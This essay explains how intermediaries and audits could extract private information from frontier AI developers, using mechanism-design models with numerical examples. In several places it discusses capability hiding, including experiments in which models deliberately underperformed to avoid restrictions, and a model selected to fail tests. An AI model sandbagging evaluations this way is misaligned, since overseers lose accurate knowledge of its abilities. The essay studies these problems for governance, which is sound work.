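# How a trusted intermediary can obtain private information from AI developers

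## What AI developers know, why they withhold it, and what an intermediary adds

Companies that build the most capable AI systems know things about them that outsiders cannot see, such as what an unreleased model can do, what data and how much computing power went into it, how it did on safety tests, and what has gone wrong with it. Governments, rival companies, insurers and the public have reasons to want this information, and the developers often have reasons to withhold it. An intermediary is a person, body or machine that receives a developer's information and determines, under stated rules, what to pass on to others. It could be an auditing firm, a government testing institute or a piece of secure hardware. Economists have studied such intermediaries since the 1970s in mechanism design, the branch of game theory concerned with which rules would lead people with private information to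 reveal it. Their results are exact, but each holds only under particular assumptions about what the parties believe and whom they trust.

### The facts at issue

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment for policymakers, treats the knowledge gap between developers and everyone else as a separate problem from the gaps in the science. Even if researchers understood AI perfectly, developers would still know things that policymakers do not about their training data, their internal test results and the safety problems they encountered.

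A government would like to know whether an unreleased model can plan a cyberattack before anyone can buy access to it, and a rival would like to know how far behind it has fallen. Developers have reason to withhold this information, because news of a strong model shows competitors what is achievable and invites regulatory scrutiny. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), Anthropic had committed to notify a US government entity if a model needed stronger protections than "ASL-2", one of the company's own safeguard levels. Google DeepMind had written that it "aims to share information" with authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed unmitigated material risk. Each developer decides for itself whether its condition has been met. Secrecy about capabilities can also make it harder for rivals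 to cooperate. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that two firms have more trouble keeping to a slow pace when each can build in private for a while before the other sees the result.

Governments want training compute figures as an early sign of what models are coming. Researchers and auditors want to know about training data because it strongly shapes a model's behaviour, and authors and publishers want to know whether their work is in it. Developers regard much of this information as trade secrets, often correctly. But as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, silence can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material, and outsiders cannot tell whether a developer is protecting a trade secret or hiding such use.

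Safety test results interest regulators, customers and insurers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that insurers need verified, standardised information to tell careful companies from careless ones, and that their premiums would then give policymakers an independent measure of risk. A developer with a bad result may fear a lawsuit or a blocked release. It may also have a good reason to withhold the result, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen is dangerous in itself. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* accepts that exception but argues that nobody has a good way to distinguish justified secrecy from hoarding. An outsider would have to see the finding to judge whether the secrecy was warranted, and an intermediary could fill that role.

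Developers also know about incidents and near misses involving their own systems. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024) notes that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, covers tangible harms from deployed systems but leaves out near misses and anticipated risks. Only the developer is likely to know about those. Other developers could learn from them, but a plaintiff's lawyer could also use them against the developer that disclosed them. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, treats information sharing and incident reporting as separate channels with different roles, and asks that each have a precise scope.

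Kolt and colleagues propose that details of training runs and techniques go only to government, while information about risk assessments, incidents, dangerous capabilities and safeguards goes to government, other participating developers and independent experts. They concede that the line is hard to draw. For example, a new method for making a model follow instructions reliably is both a safety measure and a commercial advantage.

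### How a fact stays hidden

Withholding is not always a matter of refusing to hand over a document. In a 2025 classification, Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, draw on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to distinguish four practices that can keep risks out of sight:

- Information generation: influencing which research happens and how. A firm that never tests for a dangerous skill has no bad result to hide.
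- Information visibility: controlling who sees a result, inside the firm as well as outside it.
- Perceived credibility: shaping how far others trust a piece of evidence and how they read it.
- Information acknowledgment: avoiding or limiting recognition that a risk exists.

The patterns come from other industries, so the list shows where concealment can occur, not how often AI companies practise it. It is still useful because most of the theory of intermediaries deals only with visibility. The standard models assume that the developer knows the truth about its system and chooses what to say. A developer that has arranged not to know can answer every question honestly and still tell the intermediary nothing. Of the seven groups of remedies that Ezell and Bucknall set out, mandatory experiments and risk assessments by outsiders address that case. Whistleblower protection and limits on confidentiality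 help only once somebody in the firm has something to reveal.

### Three parties and three powers

The developer has private information, and the recipient acts on whatever information it receives. The recipient may be a regulator deciding on a release, a rival deciding how fast to develop its own AI, or the public. What the intermediary between them can achieve depends on which of three powers it has.

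An intermediary may be able to run its own tests, read the logs or question the staff instead of taking the developer's word. Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, contrasts this with the usual work of computer scientists, who verify systems they control. An outside verifier faces a system run by someone else, who chooses which signals to send. Trager suggests that the companies supplying computing power could serve as regulatory intermediaries, much as financial institutions do in finance.

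An intermediary may be able to pass on less than it learns. An auditor could read every test transcript and give the regulator a one-word answer. Technology can help with this. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports on work by AVERI, an organisation that audits AI companies, that uses a secure enclave, which is a sealed computing environment for sensitive material. Carly Tryens, writing on AVERI's site, calls the enclave a "middle ground between 'share everything' and 'share nothing'". A developer that would never open its files to a competitor might share them under such an arrangement.

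The intermediary may also be able to tie consequences to reports, such as a fine, a delayed release or access to something the developer wants. Kolt and colleagues' principle of reciprocity is a mild version of this, under which only developers that contribute safety information receive it from others. This rewards taking part but does little for honesty, since a developer that contributes bland or false reports gets the same access unless somebody checks the reports.

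An intermediary can have some of these powers without the others. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) describes one that cannot enforce actions, charge or pay anyone, or compel anyone to join. It can still steer the players to a good outcome because it can verify the facts about those who opt in, and because its advice reveals so little about each of them that they lose almost nothing by joining. The result depends on having enough players that no single player's data noticeably affects the advice. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so even a published average of their answers might let each one work out a good deal about the others.

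### A running example

Suppose a developer has finished a model that is either above or below some danger threshold, and only the developer knows which. Game theorists call this private fact the developer's type. Before hearing anything, outsiders assign a probability of 0.3 to "above", which is their prior. It is a common prior if all parties hold it and know that they all do. The developer suffers a delay that counts as a loss of 10 if the recipient judges the model to be above the threshold, and loses nothing if the judgment is "below". These numbers are illustrative.

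A developer's type can be a fact about the developer itself rather than about a machine. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two rival AI firms, each of which is either rational or "crazy", meaning that it will never stop racing. Each firm starts with a belief about how likely the other is to be rational, and that probability measures how much it trusts its rival.

Now let the developer speak. A scheme is incentive compatible if each type does at least as well by reporting truthfully as by misreporting. Simply asking fails this test. If the recipient believed what it heard, a developer with a dangerous model would pay 10 for saying "above" and nothing for saying "below", so it would say "below". A developer with a safe model says "below" as well. The recipient can work all this out, and Bayes' rule gives the probability it should hold after hearing "below":

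(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.3

A statement carries no information if developers would be equally willing to make it whatever they privately know. Evidence can be informative because only some developers can produce it. For example, if a developer's model fails a hard hacking task under supervision, a more capable model could produce the same result only by deliberately underperforming.

The silence hurts safe developers too. A recipient who can only assign every model a 0.3 probability of being dangerous has to treat them all alike. Depending on how much it fears the danger, it either delays all of them, including the seven in ten that are harmless, or lets all of them through, including the three in ten that are dangerous. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites the economist George Akerlof's used-car market, where a buyer who cannot trust the seller walks away even from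 a good car. The owner of a good car would therefore gladly pay for an inspection.

Any scheme meant to do better must meet two more conditions. The first is the participation constraint, which requires that a developer do no worse by joining than by staying out. If developers can escape the delay by staying out, even a perfectly accurate test will attract no dangerous ones. The second is commitment, the ability to bind oneself to a rule in advance and keep to it even when breaking it would be advantageous. For example, an intermediary might promise to use answers only for research, but feel obliged to tell the regulator if a developer answers "above". A developer that foresees this will not answer "above".

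### The revelation principle

There are endless ways to arrange a conversation between a developer and a regulator: questionnaires, interviews, several rounds of letters, hints through third parties. Studying them one by one would be hopeless. The revelation principle makes it unnecessary. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, his Nobel lecture, states it as follows: whatever rational people would do in equilibrium under any institution, a trustworthy mediator can reproduce with a plan under which everyone reports honestly and follows the mediator's advice. (An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour from which nobody gains by departing alone.)

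A mediator can reproduce the equilibrium outcome of any institution, including one in which people lie, while everyone tells the mediator the truth in confidence. The mediator works out what each person would have said in the original institution, including any lies, and feeds those statements into it. The mediator then works out how each person would have acted on the result and recommends those actions. Anyone who could gain by lying to the mediator could also have gained by changing their own strategy in the original institution, which is impossible in an equilibrium. So if no honest scheme can produce a given outcome, no other scheme can either.

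Getting honest reports can mean giving up some beneficial trades, as Myerson shows with the example of a sale. An object is worth $0 or $80 to its seller and $100 or $20 to a buyer, each with probability one half, and each side knows only its own value. If a mediator recommends a trade whenever the buyer values the object more, at a price halfway between the reported values, a seller with a value of $0 expects to gain 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = $30 by telling the truth and 0.5 × 90 = $45 by claiming $80. The mediator can remove this incentive to lie by changing the rule for cases where either the seller reports $80 or the buyer reports $20, but not both. The trade then goes ahead with probability 5/6, at a price equal to that side's reported value. The seller with a value of $0 now expects $33.33 whether he lies or tells the truth, but one time in twelve, a trade that would have helped both sides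 does not happen.

The mediator in this argument has to keep the reports secret. If, before reporting, the seller learned that the buyer had reported $100, claiming $80 would bring him 5/6 × $80, about $67, against $50 for the truth, and the scheme would fail. The mediator also has to follow its rule, even when it can see that a sixth of the awkward cases will end in a pointless refusal. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes a trusted mediator that keeps the rule itself secret and confirms to the players only that it has certain properties, such as rewarding honesty. Whether or not the players see the rule, the theorem assumes a trustworthy mediator and doesn't explain how to find one.

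The revelation principle has other limits. An honest equilibrium may exist alongside worse ones, and the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the subject describes this as a problem the principle leaves unsolved. The simple version also assumes a single rule-maker. When several authorities separately set terms for the same developer, what it wants to tell one of them depends on what the others have offered, and the principle in its usual form no longer holds. A developer that answers to authorities in the US, the EU and the UK is in roughly this position.

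### What secrecy alone can buy

Suppose the intermediary in the running example cannot check what the developer reports. By the revelation principle, we need only consider schemes in which the developer reports truthfully. Let x be the chance of a delay after a report of "above", and y the chance after a report of "below". A developer with a dangerous model will tell the truth only if 10x is no greater than 10y, and one with a safe model only if 10y is no greater than 10x. Both conditions hold only if x equals y, which means the report does not affect the chance of a delay. In a single dealing, therefore, neither confidentiality nor clever drafting can get the truth from a developer when both types want the same verdict equally strongly.

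Paying developers to admit "above" barely helps, because the delay harms both types equally. If the payment is 9, everyone still says "below", and if it is 11, everyone says "above". At exactly 10, both types are indifferent, so honesty only just meets the definition, and no sensible regulator would rely on it. A consequence separates the types only if it falls more heavily on one than on the other, as an audit that sometimes catches a false "below" does.

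In theory, a mediator is slightly more useful when types want different things. *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) compares a mediator with free conversation over as many rounds as the parties like. When the recipient has only two possible actions, such as delaying or not delaying, neither the informed party nor the recipient gains directly from the mediator, but an outsider affected by the decision still can. In AI that outsider might be the public, although not in the running example, where x equals y whoever is watching. *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (2023) shows that a mediator can improve on plain talk only for some starting beliefs.

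An intermediary has more scope to obtain private information from rivals, because it can give them information in return. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) studies competing firms that report private facts to a mediator who cannot check their reports, pay them or punish them. The mediator commits to a rule beforehand, and the firms have a common prior. If the private fact is a firm's cost, the mediator cannot obtain any useful information, whatever the prior. A high-cost firm wants to charge more itself, but it gains less when others charge more because its margin is thin, and these two motives push its report in opposite directions. If the private fact is the strength of demand for a firm's product, honest reporting becomes possible if the weakest possible demand is far enough below the average. A firm that admits to weak demand then faces lower prices from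 its rivals on average, but in return it sometimes learns that their demand is weak too.

This result is about firms setting prices, and it may not carry over to laboratories deciding how fast to train a model. But it gives Kolt and colleagues' reciprocity principle a stronger basis than goodwill, because what a developer learns from others can sometimes make it worthwhile to tell the truth. A regulator asking one developer whether its model is dangerous has little such information to offer in return.

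## What evidence and audits can reveal in a single round

In the running example, the intermediary learns nothing from a developer's word alone. It can learn more, even in a single interaction, if some developers can prove what they say or if it can check their reports itself.

### How silence gives a developer away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, but only the seller knows how many. He can say as little as he likes, but he cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards for free and hold him to what he said.

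Suppose every number is equally likely and the seller never states the number. A buyer would then expect 50 apples and pay for 50. A seller with more than 50 could get a better price by stating the number, so he would. Buyers would then take silence to mean 50 apples or fewer, and would pay for about 25. Sellers with more than 25 would now have a reason to speak up, and so on until only the seller of an empty box stays silent. Economists call this unravelling. Vague statements don't help the seller either. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven".

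*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) reaches the same result for persuasion games, in which an interested party tries to sway a decision-maker by choosing which true facts to report. One example is a firm facing its regulator. The regulator assumes the worst about anything the firm leaves out, so the firm does best to report everything.

Evidence works well for facts that records can settle. Suppose the danger threshold in the running example is an amount of computing power used in training. Only a developer below the threshold can use its computing bills to prove that it is below. If every such developer shows its bills, the intermediary can be certain that any developer that doesn't is above the threshold, even without a confession. The intermediary can keep the bills confidential and report only that a developer is below the threshold.

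Milgrom assumes that the decision-maker can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", but partial records cannot establish this. For example, one cloud company's bills show how much computing power the developer bought there, but not whether it bought more elsewhere. The developer needs a complete set of records to prove that its total is below a given amount.

A recipient may also have too little time to read everything. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's data. In equilibrium, the seller reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item reported. Similarly, a developer that has run fifty safety tests and may submit five will submit the five with the best results. A sensible regulator will assume that the other forty-five results were no better than the worst of those five, but it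 won't learn how bad they were.

### When the proof may not exist

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. Unravelling should force them to disclose it. The obstacle associated with the paper is that outsiders may not know whether the manager has any evidence to show.

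Suppose that a developer below the compute threshold lacks proof 20% of the time, perhaps because a contractor lost the logs. Out of 100 developers, 30 are above the threshold and stay silent because they have nothing helpful to show. Another 14 are below it and stay silent because they have no proof (20% of 70). The probability that a silent developer is above the threshold is therefore

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.14) = 0.30 / 0.44 = 0.68

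This is much more informative than the prior of 0.3, but well short of certainty. A recipient that delays every silent developer delays 14 harmless ones along with the 30 dangerous ones. The probability depends heavily on how often harmless developers lack proof. If they lack it 5% of the time, a silent developer is "above" with probability 0.90. If they lack it half the time, the probability is 0.46. A rule requiring every developer to keep standard training records would therefore make silence more informative, even if no one ever had to hand the records over.

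### When proof brings no reward

Developers may also have proof but see no point in showing it. In the apple example, every extra apple raises the price, but regulators often have only a few possible responses. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) studies this case.

They give the example of a seller whose product has a quality between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A buyer will take the product with an expensive add-on only if she expects a quality of at least 0.75. In one version, the seller makes a profit only on that bundle. When the quality is above 0.5, he can prove that and reveal nothing more. The average quality above 0.5 is 0.75, so the buyer takes the bundle. He sells it half the time, whereas with full disclosure he would sell it a quarter of the time. A seller whose product has a quality of 0.9 could prove that figure, but he would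 make the same sale either way.

The running example has the same problem if the recipient is tolerant enough, for example if it delays a model only when the probability of danger is above 0.5. If no developer shows any proof, that probability stays at 0.3, the recipient delays nobody, and harmless developers have no reason to produce their bills. In another equilibrium, every harmless developer that has proof shows it, and the recipient delays the silent ones. The rules don't determine which equilibrium occurs. If the recipient instead delays at any probability above 0.2, the equilibrium in which nobody shows proof is ruled out, because the probability after silence is never below 0.3.

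Proof can even leave a developer worse off if the recipient uses it to drive a harder bargain. In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) give the example of a buyer who proves to a monopolist how much she values a good and is then charged exactly that amount. They find that when full disclosure never benefits the informed party, equilibria can range from full disclosure to none. Laboratory experiments have tested another assumption behind unravelling, that recipients are suspicious of silence.

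### A capability can be hidden but not faked

Capability is much harder to establish with evidence than computing power is. Although a developer cannot make a weak model look strong if the tester keeps the answers secret, it can make a strong model look weak by training it to fail, withholding the tools it needs or submitting an early version.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds its theory on this asymmetry, using Green and Laffont's (1986) idea of partial verification. It ranks types by the tests they can pass, so one type can imitate another if it can pass every test the other can. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the approach to dealings over many periods and defines a type's "claim set" as the types it can pass for. In the running example, a dangerous model's claim set contains both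 types, while a harmless model's contains only its own.

Both papers treat the AI system itself as the party with private information, but the same ranking applies to a developer that submits a system for testing. Unfortunately, the lie that developers can tell is also the one that pays. A high score on a hacking test proves that the model can hack. What a low score proves depends on how many developers of dangerous models are hiding what their models can do. If dangerous models always score high unless someone hides their ability, Bayes' rule gives these figures:

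| Share of "above" developers that hide it | Probability of "above" after a low score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.18 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

In the last row, the recipient learns nothing from the test. Unravelling cannot start either, because a dangerous developer could produce any evidence that a harmless one could. The result is the same as if harmless developers never had proof. A developer that wants to look strong is in a much better position, because it can prove its model's ability to investors or to a rival it hopes to discourage. Anyone who claims the same ability without demonstrating it invites suspicion.

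Bergemann and Koh's paper with Morris contains a simplified model in which this difference determines whether testing helps. A designer tests an AI system and then chooses which actions to permit. If more capable systems also have goals closer to the designer's, the designer does as well as it would with perfect knowledge of both capability and goals. Capable systems gain wider permissions by showing their ability, and less capable ones cannot copy them. If more capable systems have goals further from the designer's, testing doesn't help, and the designer can do no better than offer every system the same permissions. The running example resembles this second case, because the developers with the most to reveal are the ones that lose by revealing it.

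A developer can conceal what a model can do without planning to, because repeated selection can produce the same pattern as deliberate deception, as Bergemann and colleagues point out. If a developer tests twenty versions of a model and keeps the one that stays below the threshold, it may end up with a model that is good at failing the test. The model itself can also hold back. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which models underperformed after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions or to the removal of a skill.

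Partial verification also complicates the revelation principle. Suppose models come in three grades, severe, moderate and harmless, and a developer can make a model look one grade weaker but not two. The regulator wants to delay only severe models. If it releases every model that looks moderate or harmless, developers of severe models will make them look moderate and get them released. If it releases only models that look harmless, developers of moderate models can still get them released by making them look harmless, which developers of severe models can't do. The regulator then gets the outcome it wanted, but only because developers of moderate models misreport, and no scheme with honest reports can achieve the same outcome.

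*Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) credits Green and Laffont with the exact condition under which honest schemes are enough, called the Nested Range Condition. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that when honest schemes are not enough, finding the best scheme is NP-hard even with only two possible outcomes, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Bergemann et al. and Tian avoid the problem by assuming that if one type can pass for a second, and the second for a third, then the first can also pass for the third. This assumption is reasonable when developers can hide as much ability as they like, but less so when a tester would notice a very large drop in performance.

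When nobody can verify quality, a later event that people can observe may serve instead. Grossman notes that a buyer can't easily check how well a car is built but can easily see whether it breaks down. A full warranty can then replace proof of quality, and buyers conclude that a seller who offers less is trying to mislead them. His argument assumes that buyers dislike risk, but in the running example a warranty can work just because it costs the two types of developer different amounts. Suppose 30% of dangerous models and 1% of harmless ones cause a serious incident after release. A promise to pay 40 after an incident costs a developer 12 on average if its model is dangerous and 0.4 if it is harmless. The delay costs 10, so only a developer with a harmless model would make the promise to avoid the delay. But the promise is worth something only if the developer can still pay after a serious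 incident and someone can trace the incident to its model.

### Audits with a promise behind them

An audit makes it possible to penalise a developer for lying without waiting for an accident. Economists have studied this as costly verification since Townsend (1979). Border and Sobel (1987) and Mookherjee and Png (1989) are standard references on random audits. The revelation principle still holds when the checks are perfect. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) shows that a scheme of direct, honest reports can then reproduce the decisions and checks of any more complicated scheme.

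Suppose the intermediary announces that it will audit a share *a* of "below" reports. Assume that an audit of a false report uncovers the lie with probability *d* and, for now, that audits never condemn an honest developer. The intermediary doesn't need to audit "above" reports, because nobody gains by making a false one. A developer that gets caught loses 10 from the delay and pays a fine of 40.

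With a dangerous model, telling the truth costs 10 for certain. Lying costs 50 with probability *a* × *d* and nothing otherwise. Truth is at least as good as lying when

50 × *a* × *d* ≥ 10, or *a* × *d* ≥ 10/50 = 0.2

The intermediary must therefore catch at least one lie in five. If an audit detects half of all lies, it must audit 40% of "below" reports, and slightly more if it wants developers to strictly prefer the truth. With any other fine *F*, the share of lies it must catch is 10 / (10 + *F*):

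| Fine | Share of lies it must catch | Audit rate if audits detect half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | impossible |
| 10 | 50% | 100% |
| 40 | 20% | 40% |
| 90 | 10% | 20% |
| 190 | 5% | 10% |

Without a fine, a developer caught lying faces only the delay it would have faced if it had told the truth, so it has reason to lie unless detection is certain. An inspection regime without penalties can therefore fail even with competent inspectors.

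The detection rate is the weak point of a capability audit. An auditor that only repeats a test the developer has prepared its model to fail will detect very little. If it detects one lie in twenty, the fine has to be at least 190 even when it audits everybody. An auditor that can read training records, question staff or retrain the model to bring out hidden skills is more likely to find what the developer has hidden, so a smaller fine is enough.

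The asymmetry in evidence gives auditors some help after release. If a model that its developer reported as "below" later carries out a serious attack, the skill it showed can't have been faked. The intermediary could fine the developer in that case too. But users sometimes find abilities that the developer honestly missed, so the fine would punish ignorance as well as lying. That might still be a good policy if it led developers to test more thoroughly.

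### Audits without a promise

If everyone tells the truth under the 40% rule, the intermediary audits 28 of every 100 developers and never catches anyone lying. Each audit costs money, so after a few years somebody will ask why it is spending so much to confirm what developers have already told it. If it stops auditing, developers of dangerous models will have an incentive to lie.

Game theorists call this an inspection game. Suppose the intermediary loses 1 by auditing and gains 10 by catching a lie, and that it now decides whether to audit after seeing the report. If an audit catches half of false reports, auditing a "below" report is worthwhile only if the probability that the report is false is at least 0.2, since 0.5 × 10 × 0.2 = 1.

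There is no equilibrium in which all developers tell the truth, because the intermediary would stop auditing. Nor is there one in which every developer of a dangerous model lies. In that case 30% of "below" reports would be false, the intermediary would audit them all, and lying would no longer pay. In equilibrium, some developers lie, just often enough to leave the intermediary indifferent about auditing. If *q* is the share of "above" developers that lie, then

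0.3*q* / (0.3*q* + 0.7) = 0.2

which gives *q* = 0.14 / 0.24, or about 58%. The intermediary still audits 40% of "below" reports, since that is the rate at which a developer is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. For 1,000 developers, the two cases compare as follows:

| | Intermediary bound to its audit rule | Intermediary free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| "Above" developers that lie | 0 | 175 |
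| "Below" reports | 700 | 875 |
| Audits | 280 | 350 |
| Lies caught | 0 | 35 |
| Dangerous models that pass | 0 | 140 |

An intermediary that is free to choose when to audit carries out more audits than one bound by a rule, and still lets 140 dangerous models through. Its 350 audits cost 350 and its 35 catches are worth 350, so its net gain is zero by its own accounting. The intermediary does better when bound by a rule, even though the rule sometimes makes it pay for audits that look pointless.

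Raising the fine from 40 to 90 leaves the share of liars at 58%, because that share depends on what the intermediary gains from auditing, not on what developers lose. With the higher fine, the intermediary audits half as often, so the number of dangerous models that pass rises from 140 to about 158. Giving the intermediary a bigger stake in catching lies does reduce lying. If catching a lie is worth 100 to it instead of 10, the share of liars falls to about 5%. Perfect detection would also help, lowering the share to 26% with a catch still worth 10.

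If checks deter all cheating, a checker has nothing to find and can save money by approving everything unread. Researchers call this the verifier's dilemma in blockchains, which are shared records kept by many computers, some of which must check the others' work. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) proves a general version. If checking costs something, the checker can answer only "success" or "fail", and honest work always passes, then no system of rewards and penalties has an equilibrium in which the worker and the checker are both honest for certain. Penalties for careless checkers can therefore make cheating rarer but not eliminate it.

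Some blockchain designers get around this problem by planting deliberate errors for checkers to find. An intermediary's overseer could similarly mix files with known problems in with the real reports. With the numbers above and everyone honest, one file in five would have to be planted before auditing was worthwhile. Convincing fake files from an AI developer would also be expensive to make, and someone trustworthy would have to keep track of which files were fake. Zhao and colleagues note that planted errors work against lazy checkers but less easily against malicious ones, whose reports also need checking.

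It may be simpler not to let the intermediary decide whether to audit. A law could fix the share of reports it must audit, a public lottery could choose which ones, and a budget set in advance could pay for the work whether or not it found anything. The intermediary could still do the required audits badly, so its promise has to cover how thoroughly it audits as well as how often.

### How large a fine can a voluntary scheme collect?

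Under the audit condition, the larger the fine, the smaller the share of lies the intermediary needs to catch. With a fine of 990, it would need to catch only one lie in a hundred. But a voluntary scheme limits how large the fine can be, because developers have to agree to the scheme and can usually leave it.

Suppose membership is worth *V* to a developer, perhaps for the safety information it receives from others, and the developer can resign at any time to avoid the delay and the fine. A truthful developer with a dangerous model gains *V* − 10 from membership, so it joins only if *V* is at least 10. If an audit catches it lying, it can resign and lose only *V*, so the delay and the fine together cannot exceed *V*. A fine of 40 therefore requires membership to be worth at least 50.

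If membership is worth 30, the largest fine the intermediary can collect is 20. It must then catch a third of all lies, which means auditing two-thirds of "below" reports if an audit detects a lie half the time. If membership is worth 20, it must audit every "below" report, and if membership is worth less than 20, no audit rate is high enough. Developers that expect to deal with the intermediary again value membership more, so the threat of exclusion deters them more.

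The intermediary could ask for the 40 as a deposit before the developer reports anything, so that a liar could no longer escape the fine by resigning. But an honest developer could then lose its deposit to a false alarm. Suppose an audit wrongly condemns a harmless developer 5% of the time, and the developer then suffers both the delay and the fine, a total loss of 50. With a 40% audit rate, its expected loss from joining is 0.4 × 0.05 × 50 = 1. If the intermediary raised the fine to 400 at the same audit rate, the expected loss would be 8.2, and a harmless developer that valued membership at 5 would stay out.

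The intermediary could audit less often as it raised the fine. If it audited only as often as the truth condition required, false alarms would still cost the developer 1 on average, however large the fine. But the developer would face a small chance of losing 410, which might bankrupt a small company. Accurate audits encourage participation more than any adjustment to the fine, because they reduce the risk to honest developers and make lies easier to catch.

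Even with a deposit and accurate audits, a developer with a dangerous model won't join if membership is worth less than 10 to it. If all the harmless developers join, the recipient can infer that those who stay out have dangerous models, but this is of limited use if it cannot delay those models. If it can, a dangerous developer loses the same 10 by staying out as by joining and telling the truth, but the scheme is then effectively compulsory.

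## When repeated reporting makes truth pay

A developer that builds a series of models reports to the intermediary repeatedly, so the intermediary can limit how often the developer gives each answer and can expel a developer it catches lying. Both tools are easiest to analyse if each model's type is drawn independently, so that learning one model is dangerous gives no information about the next. But successive models often resemble each other, and facts that persist from one model to the next give developers further reasons to withhold information.

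### Ten models and three admissions

Suppose a developer has ten finished models, and exactly three of them are above the danger threshold. The developer still loses 10 by delaying a safe model, but now loses only 6 by delaying a dangerous one, because releasing it would expose the developer to liability.

In a single round, this difference doesn't help. A developer with a dangerous model would lose 6 by reporting "above" and nothing by reporting "below", so it still reports "below". A regulator could use the difference by paying 8 for each report of "above". The developer would then gain 2 by reporting "above" for a dangerous model and lose 2 by doing so for a safe one. But paying companies for each dangerous model they build would be hard to defend.

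A quota has the same effect without the payment. The intermediary announces that exactly three of the ten reports must be "above". The developer will have three models delayed whatever it does, and can choose only which ones.

| Models reported as "above" | Total cost if delaying a dangerous model costs 6 | Total cost if it costs 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Three dangerous | 18 | 36 |
| Two dangerous, one safe | 22 | 34 |
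| One dangerous, two safe | 26 | 32 |
| Three safe | 30 | 30 |

If delaying a dangerous model costs the developer 6, it names the three dangerous models. If that delay costs 12, perhaps because a more capable model earns more, the developer names three safe models instead. The intermediary then delays those three and passes all the dangerous ones, which is worse than choosing three at random. If delaying either kind of model costs 10, as in the original example, every choice costs 30 and the developer has no reason to prefer telling the truth.

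### The linking theorem

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved a general result about schemes of this kind. Their scheme links many independent copies of a decision that depends on private preferences. Each party reports a type for every copy, but must report each type as often as its known probability implies. The scheme then makes every decision as if the reports were true.

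One of their examples is a vote by two people who may care weakly or strongly about the outcome. In a single vote, both would claim to care strongly. If they vote on many questions and each can claim a strong preference on only half of them, each does best by saving those claims for the questions they care about most.

The theorem applies when the target rule is ex ante Pareto efficient, meaning that no other rule would make one party better off on average without making another worse off. The scheme then has an equilibrium in which everyone is as truthful as the quota allows, and the share of decisions that differ from the target shrinks to zero as the number of linked decisions grows. A party that reports this way also gets close to its target payoff whatever the others do. Every equilibrium therefore gives roughly the target payoffs, which the revelation principle does not guarantee.

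The proof relies on the law of large numbers, which makes the actual share of each type settle near its probability as the number of draws grows. If each model has a 0.3 chance of being dangerous, a batch of ten contains exactly three dangerous models only 27% of the time, and a quota of three forces the developer to misreport about 1.1 models on average. The average rises to about 3.7 misreports for 100 models with a quota of 30, and about 12 for 1,000 models with a quota of 300, so the share of models misreported falls. Jackson and Sonnenschein put this share on the order of 1/√K, where K is the number of linked decisions.

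The quota still allows the developer to swap labels, calling a dangerous model safe and a safe one dangerous, so a large number of reports would not be enough to make anyone honest. An efficient rule removes the motive to swap, because if a party could gain by swapping its reports without changing anyone else's expected payoff, the rule would not be efficient.

The theorem needs no payments because the developer can make only a limited number of each report, so saying "below" about one model leaves one fewer "below" for the others. *Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) establishes the exact connection with payments. Its condition is cyclical monotonicity, which means that a party cannot raise its total payoff by rotating its reports among its types. With two types, the only rotation is a swap. In the first version of the example, the developer loses 6 by reporting truthfully and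 10 by swapping, so the condition holds. In the other version, it loses 12 by reporting truthfully, and the condition fails.

They prove that quotas can achieve a rule over many rounds exactly when payments could achieve it in one. If the condition fails, linking the decisions doesn't help even with payments added. A payment large enough to make up for delaying the dangerous model, at least 12, would also lead developers to falsely report safe models as dangerous, because delaying those costs only 10. So whether a quota can work with reports alone depends on whether liability reduces the cost of delaying a dangerous model by more than the model's extra earnings raise it. This depends on courts and markets, and could differ between developers.

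### How many reports go wrong

Quotas are already in use outside AI. Ball and Kattwinkel mention universities that impose grading curves and regulators that look for doctors who prescribe opioids to an unusually large share of patients. Under a grading curve, a generous instructor must decide which students most deserve the top grade. This helps unless most of the class deserves it.

Their guarantee for a single reporting party with m types and K decisions is that the expected share of wrong decisions is at most

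(m − 1)^1.5 / (2√K)

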